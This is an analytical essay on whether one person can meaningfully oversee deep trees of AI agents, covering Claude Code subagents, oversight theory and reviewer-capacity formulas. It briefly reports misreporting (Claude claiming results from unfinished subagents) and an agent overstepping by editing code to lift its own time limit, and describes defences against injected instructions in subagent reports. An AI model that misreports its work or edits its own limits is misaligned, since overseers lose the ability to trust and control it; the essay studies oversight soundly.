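# Limits on human oversight at the top of nested AI agent hierarchies

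## One person above many layers of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts through software tools (such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web), observes the result and plans again. Many agents can also start other agents. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their reports. A *subagent* is an agent that was started by another agent and reports back to it. One agent can be both, since a subagent may split its assignment among other agents. Together they form an *agent hierarchy*, a tree in which each agent reports to the one that started it, with a person above the root. That person is the *principal*, on whose behalf the agents act and who is answerable for the result.

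Such trees can grow quickly. *Depth* is the number of layers of agents below the root, and *branching* is the number of subagents each agent starts. With branching $b$ and depth $d$, there are $b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$ agents below the root. With a branching of five, that makes 155 agents at depth three and 3,905 at depth five. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, by default lets subagents delegate down to depth five and lets each have five active children, although other limits keep a full tree of that size from running at once. At either depth, the principal normally hears only from the root agent.

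The principal is supposed to supervise all these layers of agents. Whether one person can do so meaningfully depends first on what information reaches the principal.

### Down the tree and back up

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents in some detail how it works. A developer types a request, and Anthropic's model Claude reads files, edits them and runs commands. The exchange between the developer and this first agent is the "main conversation", and the first agent is the root of any tree of agents that follows. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these tools, describes a sub-agent as a separate agent loop that starts with a fresh context, works towards a goal and reports back when it finishes. He got Claude Code to use sub-agents by asking it to document the templates in one of his projects and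 adding "Use sub-agents."

Claude can start subagents without the developer asking. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for people who build their own programs on the same software as Claude Code, explains that Claude decides when to start subagents and how many, so "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents". Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, delegates more readily than its predecessors, but Claude Code's standard instructions for that model tell it not to start subagents unless someone asks.

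In an invented example that follows Claude Code's mechanics, a developer wants a security review of a web shop before it opens. The root agent starts separate reviewers for the login code, the database and the payment code. The login reviewer reads forty files, suspects six weaknesses and starts a subagent to verify each one. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* suggests using nesting this way.

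As work passes down the hierarchy, each new agent starts with little context. Unless it is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far, a subagent sees none of its parent's history and none of the files its parent has read. It gets its own standing instructions, a message written by its parent and, usually, the project's instruction files. Anthropic therefore advises developers to include in that message any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. The verifier in the web shop works from the reviewer's paraphrase of the root agent's paraphrase of what the developer typed. If the developer mentioned in passing that schools will use the shop too, the verifier knows this only if both the root agent and the reviewer passed it on.

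The same thing happens on the way up. One verifier traces a suspected flaw through a dozen files, runs a test and concludes that an attacker can't exploit it as long as the administrator leaves a certain setting on. The files, commands and dead ends stay in the verifier's own context, and "only its final message returns to the parent". The reviewer waits for all six messages and condenses them into one real weakness and five false alarms. The root agent receives three such reports and may condense them again in its own answer. (A developer who wants a subagent's words kept intact has to include an instruction to do so.) The developer may read that the login code had one weakness and Claude has fixed it. The reviewer or the root agent may have omitted the setting on which one of the "false alarms" depended, without any agent reporting anything untrue.

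Claude Code scans each subagent's final report for text that imitates the program's own messages or mentions permission settings, and marks what it finds, because the subagent may have read a web page with instructions planted in it. It also adds a header to any report returned as a subagent's result, stating that claims of approval inside the report carry no authority from the user. The scan doesn't check whether the report is accurate. According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not yet finished. The Claude Code release history lists this bug as fixed that month (Anthropic, 2026). Even with the bug fixed, a model still writes the orchestrator's report anew, so the report may not match what the subagents did.

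### How deep the nesting goes

Until June 2026, subagents in Claude Code could not start subagents of their own. In its notes for the week of 8–12 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that they now could, with a cap of five levels to prevent runaway trees. In mid-July the company's documentation still described that cap as fixed, but on 21 July Anthropic turned nesting off by default, and within days turned it back on with a default of three layers.

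The documentation still lists three layers as the default limit as of November 2026, and users can now raise or lower it. Claude Code does not give subagents at the bottom layer the tool for starting agents, so they do their assigned work themselves. Up to 20 subagents can run at once unless the user changes that number or works in a mode that is exempt from it. There is no default spending limit. Anthropic introduced a limit of 200 total subagents per session in July but has since removed it. For bigger jobs, it offers "dynamic workflows", in which a script coordinates dozens to hundreds of agents in place of the orchestrator.

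Anthropic says these limits are meant to prevent runaway trees, runaway loops and runaway cost. These are good engineering reasons, but a tree can stay within every limit and still be far more than anyone could follow. Other systems have a similar general structure to Claude Code. OpenClaw also separates orchestrators, which can start child agents and inspect their status, from "leaf" agents at the bottom, which can't. The code-editor company Cursor has run large projects with planner agents above worker agents.

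### Why the detail stays below

Builders have a good reason to make agents report in summary, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. This limit is its *context window*, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Context windows have become large, and Anthropic (2026) gives one million tokens for Claude Opus 5. But everything an agent reads takes up space, including the output of a test run or a log file in which only two lines matter. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, so even an agent working alone eventually loses detail from its working context.

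A subagent avoids much of the problem by reading the bulky material in its own context window and returning a paragraph. Subagents can also work in parallel, run on cheaper models and operate with fewer permissions than their parent. But they save space only if their reports are short. Anthropic warns that detailed results from many subagents can fill a good part of the main conversation. There is therefore pressure to keep reports brief at every level of the tree, and it increases with the number of subagents reporting to the same agent.

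The main conversation is both the root agent's working memory and what the developer sees on screen. If the design keeps something out of the root agent's working memory, the developer doesn't see it either, even if no engineer considered what the developer should see. In the 155-agent tree, each agent writes a final message. Other subagents receive 150 of those messages, the root agent receives five, and the developer receives the root agent's account of those five.

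The detail survives for a while in the *record*, the full log of what an agent read, did and produced, as opposed to its summary. Claude Code keeps each subagent's record in a separate file, which in July 2026 was deleted after 30 days by default. A panel under the prompt shows the running tree, with a count of descendants beside each agent, and the developer can open any of them. When a background subagent finishes successfully, its row disappears, and for half a minute a line at the bottom of the screen shows where to find it. In November, Anthropic added a list from which the developer can reopen subagents that finished earlier in the session. A principal can therefore check the records, but needs a reason to open one rather than another, and in most cases only the summary could provide that reason.

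### What arrives at the top

Summaries are one of three different things that reach the principal. A summary describes work and requires no response, so the agents carry on whether the principal reads it closely or skims it. It passes through every layer, so each agent between the work and the principal has had a chance to shorten it.

When a background subagent needs permission for an action, such as running a command outside the allowed set, Claude Code asks the developer directly in the main session and names the subagent. Until 22 June 2026, it refused such actions automatically. The developer can now approve the action, or deny only that action and let the subagent continue. If the developer grants permission for longer than the single action, that permission applies to the whole session, including the main conversation.

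*Escalation* means passing a decision or a finding up to the next layer or to the principal, and Claude Code handles decisions and findings differently. Each layer shortens a finding and passes it to the layer above. A permission request goes directly to the principal in full, but the principal hasn't been following the work it comes from, and the reasoning behind it stays in the subagent's context. The permission settings also limit which actions prompt a request. In some modes a second model judges commands in the principal's place, and in another the agents skip nearly all the prompts.

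A subagent can request permission from the user more easily than it can raise a doubt. In July 2026, Anthropic listed the tool for asking the user questions among those unavailable to subagents. A verifier that can't tell whether the developer would object to a change must either decide for itself or mention the doubt in its final message and rely on the parent agent to pass it on.

The principal can also inspect the finished work itself, such as the edited code, the written report or the altered database. Since 1 July 2026, agents that a developer launches from Claude Code's list of background sessions no longer stop to ask when they finish a piece of programming in their own copy of the code. They save the changes, upload them and open a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the shared code. Because the principal sees the work itself and not a description of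 it, no layer has shortened it. But it may be very long, and it won't show which alternatives the agents tried and dropped, or what they assumed. Some work also leaves no draft to inspect, so once an agent has sent an email, for example, the principal can read it but can't hold it back.

### The worry in five steps

The case against the principal's control over such a tree goes as follows.

1. **Agents produce more than a person can review.** This is a claim about quantity, and it covers the actions of the agents as well as their output.
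2. **So what reaches the top must be filtered and summarised.** Something has to select what goes up and shorten it, and in an agent hierarchy most of that falls to the agents themselves.
3. **Filtering and summarising drop things the person needs.** There are two ways for this to happen. *Filtering loss* consists of faults the principal never hears of because some layer did not escalate them. *Compression loss* is content missing or weakened in the reports that do arrive. If the verifier's caveat about the setting never leaves the login reviewer, that is filtering loss. If it reaches the developer as "minor configuration notes", that is compression loss.
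4. **The person approves most of what arrives with little scrutiny.** The usual name for this is *rubber-stamping*: approving without scrutiny able to change the decision. Approval statistics from coding tools bear on how common it is.
5. **So approval at the top is not meaningful control.** The principal's name is on the result, but the principal's judgement had little to do with it.

Honest summaries, ordinary mistakes and a long working day would be enough for the argument to hold, without a deceptive agent or a lazy person. The argument also describes two problems, poor information and poor attention, that need different remedies. Better reports would help a diligent principal who approves faults because the reports omit them, but not an inattentive one who misses faults already on the screen. The conclusion depends on the word "meaningful", which none of the earlier steps defines, so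 two people could agree about every figure for workload, loss and approval and still disagree about whether the remaining control is meaningful.

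## What makes supervision meaningful

Laws and ethics guidelines often call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight without saying what makes it so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms and considers reducing risk the main purpose of oversight. On this view, oversight works if the person doing it can reliably keep the system from causing harm. The paper proposes four conditions for this.

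### Four conditions on the overseer

The first is *causal power*, the overseer's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. This may require a stop button for a factory robot, but for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions committee can ignore the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A permission prompt would also be a pseudo-option if the agent could get the same effect through another command that needs no permission.

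*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about the situation to decide well, even if their knowledge has gaps. They need to know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who is drunk or badly short of sleep lacks it, as does someone whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The design of the work can therefore deprive a capable overseer of self-control.

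The last condition is *fitting intentions*. The overseer has to want to reduce the risks, while giving other interests their proper weight. Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, as when a hiring manager has to pick the best candidates and also check the fairness of the software that ranks them. The principal of an agent hierarchy nearly always has such a conflict, because they want the work finished but should also look for reasons to stop it.

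On Sterz and colleagues' account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A principal who could not have known about a fault is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if a contract makes them answerable. Sterz and colleagues warn against inferring legal liability from their definition. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given situation requires.

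One of the aids they list is a tool that preselects which outputs the overseer reviews. Having less to read can improve epistemic access if the tool selects well. The same filtering appears in the argument against the principal's control, so filtering itself can't be the problem, though it hides faults when the tool selects badly.

### Control across many layers

Sterz and colleagues ask what the overseer needs, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what must be true of everything between a person and the effects of an autonomous system. Writing mainly about autonomous weapons, they argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an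 action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

The result is two necessary conditions. The *tracking* condition is that the system "demonstrably and verifiably" responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, "no matter how many system levels" come in between. This means that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different, so getting the right result is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had it. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

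In the earlier web shop example, the developer cares that schools will use the shop. Suppose the root agent leaves this out when it briefs the reviewers. The tree then does exactly the same work as it would for a shop that no school uses, so it doesn't track the developer's reason. The developer can't fix this by reading the final report more carefully, because nothing in it would look wrong.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may fairly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one meets this condition. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Something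 similar could happen with agents if the engineers who built them know how often the agents misreport but the customer who signs off on the work does not.

On this account, a person can be in control without checking each action or even being present. A tree of agents that responds to the right reasons, launched by someone who understands it, could be under meaningful human control while that person is asleep. So control isn't necessarily lost when agents produce more than anyone can review. But it then depends mostly on what happens before the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this unduly difficult. They leave open whose reasons count (the principal's, the customers' or the legislator's) and how reliably the system has to respond to them.

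### Watching agents in a laboratory

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, apply similar ideas to AI agents. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well coding agents handle ordinary analyses, and concluded that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work.
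- **Observation** of its intermediate steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as its output.
- **Control** over what it may do, for example through permissions and required approvals.
- **Intervention** in time to matter, by pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, because a user has to know when to press the pause button. In the systems Passi and Singh looked at, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason they give is that a confirmation prompt takes little work to build, while a usable record of the agent's actions is hard to design.

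One of their cases shows an error that a reviewer would miss by checking only the results. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to compute the averages for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they checked its procedure, they found that it had used a single fly's data for the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. With a less typical fly, the same procedure would have given a wrong answer that looked just as tidy.

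The scientists found this because they could read the record and knew what the method should have been. A record may not be much use unless people can interpret it in the time they have. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find out which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

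Most of this fieldwork concerned individual agents on benchmark tasks. The Magentic-One example involves several agents, and Passi and Singh point out that agents can also fail by passing each other incomplete information, but they did not study a deep hierarchy. Their four components also cover less about the overseer's state of mind than Sterz and colleagues' conditions do, though Passi and Singh note that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent.

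### The right to decide and the power to decide

Superiors in human organisations have long had the same problem. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole show that this can happen even if everyone in the chain behaves sensibly.

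In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first all the projects look alike, and at least one of them would be very bad. The superior can spend effort studying them, and then learns everything with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. The subordinate also studies them and becomes informed with probability $q$. The superior's favourite project is worth $V$ to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth $aV$ to her on average, where $a$, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well their interests agree.

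If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite and gets $V$, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she isn't informed and the subordinate makes a proposal, she has three options:

1. She can pick a project blindly. She might then hit one of the very bad ones, so this is worse than doing nothing.
2. She can refuse everything, which is worth zero.
3. She can approve the proposal, which is worth $aV$ on average, and that is more than zero.

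The supervisor approves, although she knows she might have chosen differently with better information. The subordinate has the real authority, even though she still has the right to overrule him.

The model also shows why she may not become informed. Leaving aside the effort of studying, her expected payoff is $pV + (1-p)\,q\,aV$, so the gain from being informed is $(1 - aq)V$. If the subordinate is informed nine times out of ten, this gain is 19% of $V$ when $a$ is 0.9 and 55% when $a$ is 0.5. She therefore gains less from studying when the subordinate is better informed and more trustworthy. Overload makes studying harder, so she does less of it and approves more proposals that she would have replaced had she been informed.

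The gap in information clearly applies to agents too, since the subagents have read the files and the principal hasn't. The divergence of interests also applies, though for other reasons. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate may favour a project because it is less work or good for his career. A subagent has no career, but its choices can still differ from what the principal wanted. Passi and Singh recount how a research agent from Sakana AI ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster.

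Two other assumptions are less safe. The model assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. Agents don't always do this. In the Claude Code bug, Claude reported results for subagents that were still working. The standard version of the model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing, which doesn't fit an agent that can delete a database. If either assumption fails, approving blindly is worth less than the model implies and may well be worse than refusing.

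In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where a superior who has studied nothing can still block a harmful proposal. One of the possible proposals would cause a loss, and the subordinate's information is "hard", meaning that the superior can verify it instantly and without effort. She can therefore refuse to approve a proposal until the subordinate shows her evidence that it is not the harmful one. An agent's summary is "soft" information, because the principal can only choose whether to believe it. A test that the principal can rerun with one command is much closer to hard information.

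In the model, a superior who is too busy to interfere gets more initiative from human subordinates, because they investigate less when they expect to be overruled. This benefit probably doesn't extend to AI agents, since there is no obvious reason a language model would read fewer files because a person might overrule it. If the prospect of being overruled doesn't reduce an agent's effort, an overloaded superior loses control and gains no initiative in return.

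The formal model has only two parties, but the same reasoning applies at each layer. The root agent hasn't read what the login reviewer read, and the reviewer hasn't read what its verifiers read. Real authority over whether a flaw counts as harmless may therefore lie with a verifier at the bottom that the principal has never heard of. This doesn't prove that people approve for Aghion and Tirole's reasons, since automation bias would produce many of the same approvals.

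### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, turns some of these conditions into a legal duty. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, among them many used in employment, education and law enforcement. Their providers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the text as the European Parliament approved it in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

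- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues match the last two points to causal power and self-control, and the points about understanding and interpretation to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in the article, because the law regulates what people do. They find it odd that the article singles out automation bias when exhaustion, motivation and other biases also matter. The article also requires only awareness of the bias, and an overseer could be aware of it and still give in to it. They also point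 out that the article mentions the system's output but never its input. This omission is serious for agent hierarchies, because a subagent works from a brief that another agent wrote.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed it. Most of the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices or machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hierarchy of agents that screens job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, while one that reviews a web shop's code usually would not.

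### Blame without control

Some critics think such requirements can do harm. The policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents and, as Sterz and colleagues report, questioned whether people can carry out the oversight these policies assign to them. If they can't, the requirement may mainly legitimise flawed systems, because an institution can point to the person formally in charge. Green wants institutions to gather evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them as a safeguard. Organisations also often adopt such systems because human judgement is fallible, yet then rely on the same fallible people to catch the errors.

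OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, quoted by Passi and Singh, assured users that "you're always in control" because the system asks permission before consequential actions and they can interrupt it. If users are always in control, they are also at fault when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

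One argument for having a named approver is that somebody has to answer for what agents do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current technical protocols can establish that an agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action. They propose a registry that ties AI systems to one or more identified legal persons. Having to answer for a decision may also make people more careful beforehand. Sterz and colleagues expect that it often will, but they add that overseers who have to file a report only when they override the system may leave bad outputs alone.

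This reply is right about liability, but a legal person can be a company, so the name need not be that of whoever clicked "approve". Making people answerable helps with prevention only if they are able to act on it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less than overseers who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The finding doesn't show how well they supervised, but it suggests that putting someone's name on an approval won't do much for their sense of responsibility unless they also have a real choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may find it hard to enforce responsibility against people who lacked control.

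### A stop button and two correct lines

Suppose the web shop's developer has a working stop button and receives a two-line summary: "The login code had one weakness, which is now fixed. Five other suspected weaknesses were false alarms." Both lines are correct. The developer is well rested and wants the shop to be safe, but has no access to the record.

The example assumes that the developer has self-control and fitting intentions. The developer has partial causal power. They can halt the agents during the work, but most of it is over by the time the summary arrives, and halting the agents does not undo what they have already done. The developer can also refuse to open the shop, which is more useful in this case than being able to halt the agents.

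The developer lacks epistemic access, even though the summary is true. One of the "false alarms" is harmless only while a certain setting stays on, and the developer has no way of knowing that it must stay on. The developer would also receive the same two lines in a second run where a verifier misread a file and the flaw was real. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they wouldn't believe it if it were false. The developer in the first run has a true belief but can't tell whether it would pass that test. Since the summary is the same in both runs, it gives the developer no reason to press the button in one and not in the other.

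Sterz and colleagues require only sufficient knowledge, and a track record can supply it. Home buyers, for example, rely on a surveyor's short report without being thought reckless. If the developer knew that agents of this kind, briefed in this way, miss a serious flaw once in a thousand reviews, a two-line summary might well be enough for a small shop, though not for a bank. That knowledge would come from testing the agents beforehand, and the developer in the example has only the summary.

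The other standards give mixed results. The tree may have responded to the developer's reasons, but the developer can't verify this without the record, so no one in the example can show that the tracking condition is met. The tracing condition could be met if the developer understands what such agents can and can't do and accepts being answerable for them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the developer has formal authority and the agents have real authority. Of Passi and Singh's components, the developer has intervention and some control but lacks observation. If Article 14 applied, the stop button might satisfy its last point, but the developer would still be unable to monitor the work for anomalies.

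Giving the developer the record would remove the obstacle to observation only if they had time to read it. Naming the setting in the summary and attaching the verifier's test would be a smaller addition and might achieve more. The developer could then turn the setting off, rerun the test and see whether the attack succeeded.

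## How much agent work one person can review

A principal who has the full record of a job still needs time to read it, and closer reading takes longer. Speed alone means little, because a reviewer can approve items quickly without reading them. It therefore makes sense to measure review as a rate at a stated quality, such as 120 items an hour at a catch rate of 50%. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty items under review that the reviewer stops.

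How fast a principal can review agents' work limits how many agents they can deal with directly and how much of the work further down a hierarchy they can look at.

### The fan-out formula

Research on robots produced a simple formula for how many machines one person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from a robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops and waits. Two quantities describe it:

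- **Neglect time** ($NT$) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level.
- **Interaction time** ($IT$) is how long the person needs to bring it back up to that level. Olsen and Goodrich prefer to speak of "interaction effort", because most of it is thinking and not pressing buttons.

One cycle of neglect and attention lasts $NT + IT$, and the person is busy for $IT$ of it. The robot therefore takes up a fraction $IT/(NT + IT)$ of the person's time. If that fraction is a tenth, the person can run ten such robots, so the number of robots, or *fan-out*, is the inverse of the fraction:

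$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each robot runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can operate ten robots, a fan-out of ten. While the person attends to one robot, the other nine are running.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use a robot's tolerance of neglect to work out whether its operator has time for other tasks or robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, rearrange the equation to calculate interaction effort from measured fan-out, which is useful because an observer can't easily tell whether a user is thinking about a robot or daydreaming.

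A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user is worse off. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but the robot gets no more done. A user who doesn't trust the robot will interrupt it sooner. Interaction effort also rises with fan-out, because each extra robot gives the user more to remember.

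The formula also assumes that the person is free, and paying attention, at the moment a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct it for three kinds of waiting. A machine may wait in a queue while the person deals with another one. It may wait because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help, which they call a loss of situation awareness. And it waits while the person works out what to do, which they count as part of interaction time. Writing $WT$ for the first two, the formula becomes:

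$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If the robot with nine minutes of neglect time waits two minutes on average before getting its minute of attention, fan-out falls from ten to four.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes on their own, and the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice when a drone needed attention. In a highly automated version, which should have removed most of the other waiting, the prediction still fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell present the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a forecast. They also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the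 time.

### When the machines are language-model agents

For an agent, neglect time ends when it needs an answer or when its work falls below standard. An agent that needs an answer may stop and wait, but one whose work has gone wrong usually carries on and may report that it has finished. Olsen and Goodrich found that a robot could similarly be closing in on its target at full speed while driving into a dead end. Users often spotted the dead end before the robot did because they could see the whole map. The principal of an agent hierarchy rarely has a comparable overview, so problems probably go unnoticed for longer with agents than with drones.

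Interaction time changes even more, because most of it is reading. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. An hour of uninterrupted output would therefore take six to nine hours to read. If a person reads everything, interaction time is at least six times neglect time, and fan-out is less than 1.2, however long the agent can work alone. To run ten agents, a person would have to keep interaction time to a ninth of neglect time, and could then read less than 2% of what the agents write.

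Agents pause their writing to wait for tests and searches. One request to a coding agent typically leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words, according to a figure Long and colleagues take from Anthropic. Reading that many words takes about 13 minutes at average speed, not counting the time needed to check the work.

The drone model also treats the machines as independent, whereas coding agents often edit the same files or need each other's results. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping code changes had taken longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

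Finally, fan-out counts only the machines that the person deals with directly. In an agent hierarchy, the person normally deals only with the root agent, however many agents are below it. The formula can be used to limit how many trees a principal runs at once, but it doesn't measure how much of the work inside each tree the principal has reviewed.

### Three sessions at a time

People who run several coding agents at once seem to settle on small numbers. In June 2026, Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 researchers and developers in their own organisation who did this regularly. Eight of them usually had three sessions open at once. The most each had ever run ranged from three to eight, though one could also hand small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

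The 14 participants mostly started a second session because they were waiting for the first, and all of them found that keeping track of the sessions took real effort. One said that a person's brain would be "fried quickly". Participants most reliably missed errors and requests for clarification, so they would come back to a session and find it stuck. This kind of waiting, for a person to notice a problem, also reduced capacity the most in the drone simulation.

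Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to reduce this effort. It identifies which tasks can run at the same time, logs each session, and has a dashboard that flags agents that need attention. In August, 16 other employees tried it. Each worked on two small software projects, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes per project to work on six tasks.

| Average per participant | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
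|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, self-rated (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Only the first four differences are statistically significant. In terms of the fan-out formula, the dashboard seems to have cut waiting time, and people ran about one more agent as a result. It did little to shorten the part of interaction time spent judging the work. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine of the 16 participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

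Some participants also felt they knew the work less well. Checking each session by hand had been tedious, but two of them said it had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. If so, a dashboard could make it easier to watch agents but harder to step in when one goes wrong.

The 63% rise in speed measures output. Participants didn't have to review the code, and the study did not measure how accurately they could verify it, so it is unclear whether the extra tasks received less scrutiny. The sessions were short, and most participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel. All participants dealt directly with every agent they had started, which the principal of a deep hierarchy can't do.

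### A tree with 625 workers

A tree with a branching factor of five and four layers below the root has $5^4 = 625$ workers in its bottom layer. If each worker takes 20 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a file or sending a message, together they take 12,500. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can review 120 an hour, or just under 1% of them. If that person spends only 70% of the time reviewing, they can review 84 an hour, or 0.7%. Reviewing every action would take more than a hundred people working without a break.

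The rate of 20 actions an hour per agent is an assumption, and Claude Code doesn't allow a tree of this size by default. But it does allow 20 subagents to run at once by default, and at the same rate they would produce 400 actions an hour, over three times what one person can review at 30 seconds each. Step 1 of the argument against the principal's control, that agents produce more than a person can review, therefore doesn't require an enormous tree.

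In practice the principal doesn't see the workers' actions one by one. Four reporting layers sit between them, made up of 125 agents, 25 agents, five agents and the root agent. If each layer escalates a fifth of what it receives, 12,500 items per hour shrink to 2,500, then 500, then 100, and 20 reach the principal.

Whether the principal can keep up with twenty items an hour depends on how long each one takes to review. Twenty items take ten minutes at 30 seconds each, but two hours at six minutes each. At the slower pace, the principal falls behind by ten items every hour and ends an eight-hour day with another eight hours of reading left. Thirty seconds may be enough to see that an agent has deleted the wrong file, but six minutes would be quick for checking whether a suspected security flaw is really a false alarm, as in the web shop example.

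The result is also very sensitive to how readily the agents escalate. If each agent above the bottom layer has $b$ agents reporting to it, and agents escalate a share $e$ of their items through $d$ reporting layers, the principal receives $20 \times (be)^d$ items an hour. In the example, $be$ is exactly 1, because five agents each pass on a fifth, so the load stays at 20 however deep the tree is. If they each passed on a quarter instead, a change that would seem minor in any single agent, the principal would get 49 items an hour. If they each passed on a tenth, the principal would get about one.

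### Management by exception

Human organisations have long used the same arrangement, called *management by exception*, in which subordinates deal with routine matters and pass up only those they can't handle. In the economist Luis Garicano's formal model of this, published in 2000, workers learn to solve the common problems and refer the rest to specialists above them. A specialist's knowledge can then serve many workers, and the organisation can handle far more problems than the people at the top could look at.

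The strongest reply to step 1 is that reviewing everything was never the principal's job, so it isn't a problem that agents produce more than a person can review. A hospital director doesn't read every patient's chart, and few people would conclude from this alone that the director has no control over the hospital.

Foster (2026) similarly argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that close supervision may be feasible with one agent but not with hundreds, so human attention becomes a scarce resource to allocate. He wants explicit escalation policies that state when an agent should pause and ask. These policies have to balance the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of an irreversible error. He adds that the agent itself may need to reason about whether to escalate.

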